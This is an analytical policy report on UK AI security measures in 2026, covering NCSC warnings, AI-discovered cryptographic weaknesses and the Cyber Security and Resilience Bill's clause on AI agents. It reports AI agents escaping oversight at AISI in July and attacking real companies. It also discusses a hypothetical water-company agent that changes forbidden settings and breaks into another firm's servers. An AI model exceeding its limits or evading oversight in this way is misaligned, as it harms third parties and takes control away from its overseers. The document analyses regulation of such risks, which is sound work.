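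The government's best-developed measure was using AI for cyber defence. Two pilots had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems, and the government planned to extend the pilots. It is hard to say how much this improved security without knowing how many of those weaknesses an attacker could have used. But ministers could do this work without a new law or a company's agreement to be regulated.

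Planning for incidents involving agents was at an earlier stage. The NCSC and AISI were working out how to respond to incidents that might spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The announcement also mentioned "AI verification", which means checking whether a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system are true. This would be valuable to a government that has to take many of those claims on trust, but the announcement promised only more details in the coming months.

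That afternoon, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argued that risks were now appearing earlier, while companies were still developing their models, and that several of the usual ways of managing these risks had fallen behind. AISI offered to work with developers on practices that might later become formal standards, but wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It has no power to do so, and companies were free to ignore its advice.

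The legal measures were the most tentative. Ministers said they would "explore" strengthening parts of the bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI, including systems that escape human control. They would also look at ways to identify and report near misses, such as an attack that fails only because a maintainer is suspicious. A rule that applied only when someone suffered harm might not have covered the AISI case. Later in October the government added a clause on AI agents to the bill.

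The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce took on the wider work. It could make departments work together, which had become harder since Burnham split AI security from cyber policy in July, but it could not impose duties on companies.

In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the moment with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate with just four inspectors. He said earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws, and praised AISI as one such institution.

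The comparison with factory inspectors works against Narayan to some extent, because the inspectors had laws to enforce, while AISI has the expertise but no law to enforce. But Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and he now attended Cabinet, which gave him more influence than a junior minister usually has. He also had a fair point about the limits of national action, since anyone can download increasingly capable open models.

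MPs began scrutinising the package the next day. At the opening hearing of an inquiry into AI, they heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from AISI and senior officials. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that it would compare the proposed protections with this evidence, including on how companies test their models and report incidents.

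### The NCSC's warning in November

The NCSC was meanwhile more worried about ordinary attackers. Its November 2026 press release, *Cyber chief*, warned that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The agency blamed years of underinvestment ("tech on the cheap") for leaving old weaknesses that AI could find and exploit, and called for urgent spending on resilience.

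This warning was more urgent than the NCSC's forecast of May 2025, in which the agency saw only a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable by 2027. The two are not directly comparable, because the forecast was about vulnerability and the warning was about attacks. But the agency was now warning the public about a specific danger and giving a date for it.

It proposed a remedy for the owners of the systems to carry out, not the developers of the models. That makes sense for a weakness that has been in a water company's network for ten years, because fixing it stops attackers whichever model they use. But the two years from November 2026 to November 2028 may be too short. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen the duties on many of these organisations, was still in Parliament, and some of its duties would then have to wait for secondary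 legislation. Replacing old industrial equipment can also take years after a company decides to pay for it.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

At the start of December, the public learned that researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves that a website or a piece of software is genuine. In a joint statement, the companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there (Anthropic, 2026).

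The news travelled in this order, as far as the public record shows:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| In the months before December | Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses and reported them to the US government |
| By 3 December | The NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels |
| 2 December | Three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use |
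| 3 December | The NCSC confirmed publicly that the discovery was new and valid |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI published their joint statement |

The NCSC has not said when its American partner told it, so it may have known for weeks or only for a day or two. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had consulted closely with the US government over what to disclose and when, but they did not mention any British body or give exact dates for the discoveries.

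On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read once they could decrypt it. Data that must stay secret for ten years may therefore already be at risk.

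There was some confusion at first because Anthropic had published research two days earlier on a theoretical attack against the mathematics behind the newer methods. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the new encryption threat was separate from that research. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms affected and referred questions about who made the discovery to the Americans. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. He said about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

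The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that Burnham's office agreed with the American assessment that the risk was serious but not imminent. The NCSC told organisations to act urgently but keep to its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should move by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew the details of what they had found, brought their move forward to the first half of 2027. As technology companies with modern systems, they can probably change faster than a hospital or a railway, but the gap of more than three years is still significant.

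The NCSC can't fine an organisation that misses the British deadlines. Whitehouse said of the deadlines, "These aren't optional," and he was right that missing them is risky.

No UK law appears to have required either company to tell the British government. The reporting duties in the NIS Regulations depend on disruption to a service, and a mathematical discovery in an American laboratory does not cause any. AISI's agreements with the two companies are voluntary. Even a duty to report near misses, like the one ministers were considering in October, might not have applied, because no agent had attacked anyone.

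A capability trigger could have covered the discovery. Parliament might require a developer to notify the NCSC if its model finds a serious weakness in cryptography that British public services use. The case against such a rule is that each extra government that learns of a weakness increases the chance of a leak, and the NCSC did find out about this one through a channel that has worked for decades. But that channel depended on the US government's willingness to share, and a few months earlier the same government had delayed AISI's access to new models. If the US government had asked the companies to keep the discovery secret, a British duty to report it would have forced them to disobey one government or the other.

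## The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its clause on AI agents

While ministers put off a law on AI developers, they added a clause on AI agents to a cyber security bill already in Parliament. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends the NIS Regulations, the 2018 rules for operators of essential services. It contained nothing on AI agents when the government introduced it on 12 November 2025. Ministers tabled the clause on 19 October 2026, after that summer's incidents, and the House of Lords agreed to it a week later.

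The government had designed the bill for organisations such as water companies and hospitals, and that design partly determines how the clause can affect an AI developer.

### Who the bill covers

At second reading in the Commons, a minister called the bill's scope "tight" and said the government had chosen to focus on essential services whose failure would threaten lives, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*. The bill still adds several kinds of company to the 2018 regime. The thresholds below come from the bill as introduced.

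| Newly covered | Threshold | Why the government wanted them in |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 1 megawatt of computing load, or 10 if the owner runs the centre only for itself | Hospitals, banks and many others store data in them |
| Large load controllers | Control of 300 megawatts of demand from smart appliances | A hacker could upset the electricity grid by switching many appliances at once |
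| Managed service providers | Medium-sized and large firms | They run other organisations' IT and have deep access to it |
| Critical suppliers | None; a regulator chooses them one by one | An attack on one supplier can stop an essential service |

Managed service providers were the least controversial addition. When the previous government consulted on regulating them, 86 per cent of respondents were in favour, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate* (2026). In Westminster Brief's transcript of the Lords second reading, the minister said these firms become more attractive to attackers as more organisations rely on them.

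These firms do have to consider AI as a tool that attackers use. A managed service provider must take account of the state of the art when it protects its systems. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, the minister told the Commons committee that this meant considering new techniques attackers might use, including AI. So when AISI reports that a model can take over a company network, an IT contractor may have to improve its defences, but the model's developer has no new duty.

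Developers of AI models do not appear in the table, and ministers had told Parliament in February that the bill did not specifically bring them into scope. The word "specifically" left some doubt, because the 2018 regulations already cover cloud computing services, and a company that sells access to a model over the internet is arguably renting out shared computing power. UK Parliament's list of amendments includes one that Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, tabled in the Lords to find out whether a "relevant digital service" included large language models and chatbots. If it did, the developer would have to keep its own service secure and report attacks on it, but would not become responsible for what its customers did to other people.

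### How a regulator designates a critical supplier

The bill as introduced lets a regulator designate a supplier as critical if four things are true:

- it supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regime already covers
- it relies on network and information systems to do so
- an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential or digital service
- the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in some part of the UK.

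The regulator must tell the supplier what it proposes and give it a chance to respond. A laboratory that analyses blood tests for several large hospitals would be an obvious candidate for designation, since the hospitals would have to cancel operations if hackers shut it down. A company that prints the hospitals' leaflets would fail the third test. Suppliers of any size can be designated, so a small IT firm below the threshold for managed service providers could still qualify if a hospital depended on it.

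In written evidence to the Commons committee, PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group that wants to pause the development of frontier AI, pointed out that the bill gave designated critical suppliers no baseline duties. Ministers have to set those duties in secondary legislation. Until they do, a regulator could designate an AI developer as a critical supplier but would have no duties to enforce against it.

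### What organisations would have to report

Under the 2018 regulations, operators must report incidents that significantly disrupt their service, so a power company may never have to report an intruder who spends a month inside its network without switching anything off. The bill would close much of this gap. It would extend reporting to significant incidents that affect the security of systems even if the service carries on, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

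The organisation would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, identifying itself, the affected service and the incident. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it would have to send a fuller report on the nature of the incident and its consequences, as far as it knew them. The NCSC would receive both at the same time as the regulator, so it could warn other companies while the attack was still going on.

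Data centres, managed service providers and regulated digital services would also have to identify and notify the customers the incident had probably harmed. These warnings may be hard to tell from fraud, because genuine breach notices, like phishing emails, often contain a request to change a password. Business Quarter cited a survey in which 46 per cent of UK adults had questioned whether a message they received was genuine, though the email company that commissioned the survey had an interest in the answer.

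The significance of an incident depends on measures such as how many users it affects, how long it lasts and how large an area it covers, none of which concerns its cause. A six-hour outage of a water company's control system counts the same whether an AI agent or a burst pipe in the server room caused it.

### The proposal to flag AI in incident reports

PauseAI UK argued in January 2026 that ignoring causes in this way was a weakness. Conventional software usually fails because of a mistake in its code, which an engineer can find and correct. A machine-learning system's behaviour emerges from training, so it may fail because of a pattern that nobody wrote or reviewed. If a hospital's AI system fails in a new way and the hospital reports only how many patients the failure affected, nobody learns that the same model might fail in the same way at a power station.

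The group proposed three changes to the reporting rules. A new kind of failure involving an autonomous or adaptive system would count towards an incident's significance, even if someone had prevented the harm. The report would have to describe the system and its part in the incident. The NCSC, as the national incident response team, would then have 72 hours to pass the technical details to AISI, which could look for patterns and warn other sectors.

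This would have been a small burden and given AISI information that companies otherwise share only by choice. But a water company can't easily tell whether a failure is new to its sector. The group expected regulators to keep a shared register of known failures and wanted companies to report when in doubt. Until regulators built that register, cautious companies might report every odd answer from a chatbot.

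The proposal would also have missed many attacks made with AI. It covered incidents in which the AI system's own behaviour was a direct cause or a significant contributing factor, but a hospital that receives a convincing phishing email usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone which model.

PauseAI UK thought the most important problem was that the bill did not require organisations to be able to switch off an AI system safely, or to have a fallback once they had. A company with no manual alternative might keep a compromised system running because switching it off would cut off the service. The group also wanted ministers to report to Parliament on the Act at least every two years instead of every five, and sooner if AI capabilities jumped. AISI estimated a doubling time of about five months for cyber tasks, which would mean about 12 doublings in five years.

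The amendments did not depend on the organisation's aim of stopping frontier AI development, although that aim gives it an obvious interest in stressing the dangers. Six months later, the summer's incidents made the amendments on near misses and shutdown look sensible. In August the NCSC advised organisations that use AI agents to log what the agents do and to keep the ability to "pull the plug", CIR Magazine reported.

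### Fines and national security directions

The 2018 regulations cap fines at £17 million, which a very large company might treat as a routine business expense. Under the bill as introduced, the maximum fine would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, for the most serious breaches, and £10 million or 2 per cent for lesser ones. For a water company with a turnover of £1 billion, the highest fine would rise from £17 million to £40 million. Peers also debated whether executives should be personally liable, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*.

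The bill would also let the secretary of state give orders directly to regulated organisations when a threat to their systems endangers national security. Any order would have to be necessary and proportionate. A minister might tell a hospital trust to monitor its network more closely, or an energy company to disconnect a system that hackers had compromised. An organisation that disobeyed could be fined up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

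This power could stop an AI agent in some circumstances. For example, if an electricity company's agent were damaging the grid, the minister could order the company to isolate it. The minister could not give such an order to the agent's developer unless the regime also covered the developer. The power would not apply to an agent that ran on a server abroad and belonged to nobody covered by the regime.

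Secret directions are hard for Parliament to check. On 10 February Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked the minister to confirm that someone in Parliament could scrutinise directions even when the published version was redacted, and the minister said yes. Two weeks later, after the committee had received a letter on the subject, Spencer raised that answer again in a point of order. The exchange is in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026). Scrutiny matters more when directions concern AI, because a direction to stop using a particular model could harm its developer's business without the public knowing why.

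Some MPs wanted a power written for AI emergencies. In June, Alex Sobel's proposed clause *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) limited such emergencies to cases where an AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network, "whether through autonomous or non-autonomous means". That wording would have covered criminals using AI as a tool as well as agents acting by themselves. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that peers took up the idea of a "kill switch" in early September and called it a "vital safety net".

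### What the October clause does

On 12 October, ministers promised to look at the bill again. Narayan told Parliament at the time that the country could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The clause on AI agents appeared a week later.

The clause on AI agents is triggered by an incident, specifically a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. A model's hacking ability, however advanced, would not meet this condition if the people responsible for the model kept oversight and control of it.

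The clause leaves ministers to define both "AI agent" and "loss of oversight or control" in regulations. A definition of "AI agent" that included any software acting without human approval would cover the automatic controls that have opened and closed valves in waterworks for decades. If the definition covered only language models that plan their own steps, a company might avoid it by building the same product slightly differently.

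The second definition is harder. The House of Lords Library describes autonomous AI systems as able to make decisions without ongoing human guidance, and notes that some experts fear future systems could evade human control altogether. Regulations need a more exact definition. During its own incident in July, AISI had clearly lost oversight of its agents, but staff stopped them soon after noticing the problem and could probably have done so at any time. A definition based only on the ability to switch an agent off might therefore exclude that incident.

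The regulations will also have to settle whose control counts. Suppose a criminal gets round an AI agent's safeguards and orders it to attack a bank. The criminal fully controls the agent, but its developer has lost control of how people use it. A large share of ordinary misuse could meet the condition if the test is the developer's control, but hardly any would if the test is whether the agent obeys the person instructing it.

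Ministers can also use regulations to provide for inspections and penalties. Smith, a critic of the clause, wrote that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require them to test their own models and punish those that refused. She was describing the widest use ministers might make of it. Even so, a legal power to order tests would be new in the UK, where AISI depends on companies' consent. If a regulator could order a test only after an agent had escaped control, rather than at any time, the tests would help to investigate accidents but would not screen new models.

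According to Telecompaper, the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. This answers part of PauseAI UK's complaint that nobody was collecting the evidence. The government also committed to limit overseas information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan and South Korea, which have their own AI institutes, are not included.

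MPs had little opportunity to examine any of this. They had finished debating the bill in June, four months before the clause existed, and the two Lords committees that check bills for constitutional problems and excessive ministerial powers had reported in July. Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage where substantive amendments could be made, which left Monday 26 October as probably the only real chance to scrutinise it. Her complaint was fair, because when a clause leaves its main definitions to regulations, which Parliament can't normally amend, the debate on the clause is the best opportunity to make ministers explain what they intend.

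The late timing is easier to excuse than the missing definitions, because the incidents happened in July and August and waiting for another bill might have taken years. But ministers could have put rough definitions in the bill and kept a power to revise them as agents changed.

### Whether the clause reaches foreign developers

Smith wrote that the clause would let ministers regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". The government's factsheet, *Agentic AI resilience measures*, says the measures are not a scheme for governing AI in general. Both could be true, because a law can apply to foreign companies and still address only one kind of problem.

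The foreign reach is not unusual. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill's new categories cover any entity that provides the relevant services in the UK, wherever it is established. A law that exempted foreign companies would be of little use for cloud computing, which American firms dominate, and even less for frontier AI.

The harder question is how close a developer must be to an essential service. Smith gave the example of an energy company or data centre that uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one. The model and its developer, she argued, could then both come within the bill as a critical supplier. Under the tests in the bill as introduced, the answer depends on how the energy company uses the model:

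| How the energy company uses AI | Could a regulator designate the developer? |
|---|---|
| It pays an American developer for a hosted model that helps to balance the grid minute by minute | Probably, if losing the model would disrupt supply |
| Its staff use the same developer's chatbot to draft emails | No, because an outage would be only a nuisance |
| It buys the model through a cloud company | Less likely, because the cloud company is the direct supplier |
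| It downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines | Very unlikely, because the service no longer depends on the developer's systems |

So Smith's argument works for a hosted model in an important role but is weak for an open-weight one. If DeepSeek's offices in China lost power, a British energy company could keep running its downloaded copy of the model. Tampering with the file before the company downloaded it would be an exception, but even then a regulator would have to show that publishing a file for anyone to use counted as supplying the company directly.

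The critical supplier route is also limited to the security of the systems used to provide a supplier's goods or services. A regulator could use it to ask whether hackers could take the hosted model offline or corrupt its answers, but it gives no obvious basis for asking whether the model is good at hacking other people's systems.

The October clause might go further, since ministers could use it to make regulations about the agents themselves. The factsheet's assurance is evidence of what this government intends, but it is not part of the law. A later minister could use the clause as widely as its text allowed, subject to Parliament's approval and to challenge in the courts. If ministers want the limit to last, the safest option is to write it into the clause.

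Foreign companies could also be affected through their British customers. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reports that in August the government floated further measures for essential services, including a potential ban on buying from risky vendors. Such a ban would be easier to enforce than a fine on a company with no British assets, because the British customer would have to comply. It could keep a Chinese model out of the water industry, but it would not stop a criminal from using a downloaded copy.

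MPs were less willing to address Britain's dependence on foreign technology in general. In June they voted 255 to 77 against a clause requiring a strategy to deal with it, according to Valerie Vaz MP. The government was therefore taking powers over suppliers it could not easily replace. This makes Smith's fear that a developer might delay releasing its models in Britain somewhat more plausible, though a careful developer would have little reason to delay if the rule applied only after an agent had escaped control.

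### Three cases

The three cases below make the duties easier to compare. In the first, a model completes a simulated attack in an AISI test, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with Zero Energy. In the second, a criminal uses a commercial model to break into an NHS hospital's computer systems. In the third, a water company uses an AI agent to adjust pumps to save electricity, and the agent starts changing settings it was told to leave alone.

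| Case | Law in force in December 2026 | Once the bill's own duties apply | Only if ministers make regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model completes AISI's simulated attack | No duty on the developer or AISI to report or act on the result | No change | Probably none, because the model did what its testers asked |
| Criminal uses a model against a hospital | Hospital protects its systems and reports significant disruption within 72 hours; criminal commits an offence | Hospital also reports within 24 hours, and reports serious intrusions that have not disrupted care; its IT contractor may have to report too | Duties on a designated supplier; duties on the developer if misuse counts as loss of control |
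| Water company's agent exceeds its limits | Company manages the risk and reports significant disruption to supply | Company also reports serious incidents that have not disrupted supply | Duties triggered by the loss of control itself, perhaps on the developer as well as the company |

The AISI test shows that capability alone does not trigger the October clause. The model breaks into every machine on the network, but this has no legal consequences because the network is simulated and the testers wanted the model to succeed. If the agent left the test network and attacked a real company, as agents did in July, the clause's condition might be met. The regulations would then have to say whether the tester, the developer or both had a duty to report the attack. A rule written only for companies that sell or use AI agents might not cover AISI.

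The hospital in this case has more duties than anyone else involved but knows the least about the attack. It can report that someone stole a password at 2 am and encrypted the patient records by 4 am. The developer may hold a log of the conversation in which its model planned the attack, and it could block the account and warn other targets. The bill as introduced would not require the developer to hand over that log or warn anyone. The police may be able to obtain the log with a court order, but first they have to find out which model the criminal used. If he ran an open-weight model on his own computer, no developer has a log.

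The bill would help if the attacker got in through the hospital's IT contractor. A medium-sized or large contractor would itself have to report the incident and tell the customers who were probably affected, so a second hospital with the same contractor might have time to disconnect.

The water company's duties depend on what the agent does. NIS duties apply to a company that supplies at least 200,000 people, and they cover faults as well as attacks, so it would not matter that nobody had hacked the agent. If the agent cut off a town's water, the company would have to report it under the present law. If an engineer instead noticed the strange settings after ten minutes and switched the agent off before anyone lost water, the company would probably not have to report it under the present law. The bill might require a report if the company judged the impact significant, but it could easily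 decide that a ten-minute fault with no effect on customers was not. Regulations under the October clause could require a report because the agent had escaped control, whether or not anyone lost water.

The Bill does not explicitly require companies to be able to switch off their agents. But a regulator could argue that a company with no means of stopping its agent had failed to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and would probably cite the NCSC's August guidance as evidence. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) explains that providers and users of agents also face several overlapping British and EU legal regimes, depending on what the agent does, where it operates and who uses it.

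The bill's ordinary rules may not cover a variation on the third case, in which the agent leaves the pumps alone but gets out onto the internet and breaks into a software company's servers. The water company may have nothing to report, because the water supply is normal and its own network is undamaged. The software company is the victim, but it may have no duty to report either, because it provides no essential service. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026, and only regulations on loss of control would clearly cover it.

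### Where the bill stood in early December

The bill had by then taken more than a year. The King's Speech in May 2026 allowed it to continue into a new session of Parliament, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). It passed its final Commons stages on 16 June and moved to the Lords. Peers began examining it in detail on 1 September and agreed the AI clause on 26 October.

The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. MPs can accept the Lords' amendments, reject them or propose their own. Business Quarter reported that peers were due to examine amendments from the Commons on 7 December. The two Houses had not agreed a final text by 6 December. The AI clause was the government's own and Labour had a large majority in the Commons, so MPs were unlikely to remove it.

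If peers accepted the Commons amendments, the bill could receive royal assent soon afterwards. If they did not, it would go back to MPs, and the Houses could exchange amendments several times. The clause's duties would not take effect at royal assent, because the government still had to consult industry, write the definitions and get the regulations through Parliament, which it could hardly do before 2027. Until the duties took effect, the clause would not require a company that lost control of an AI agent to tell anyone.
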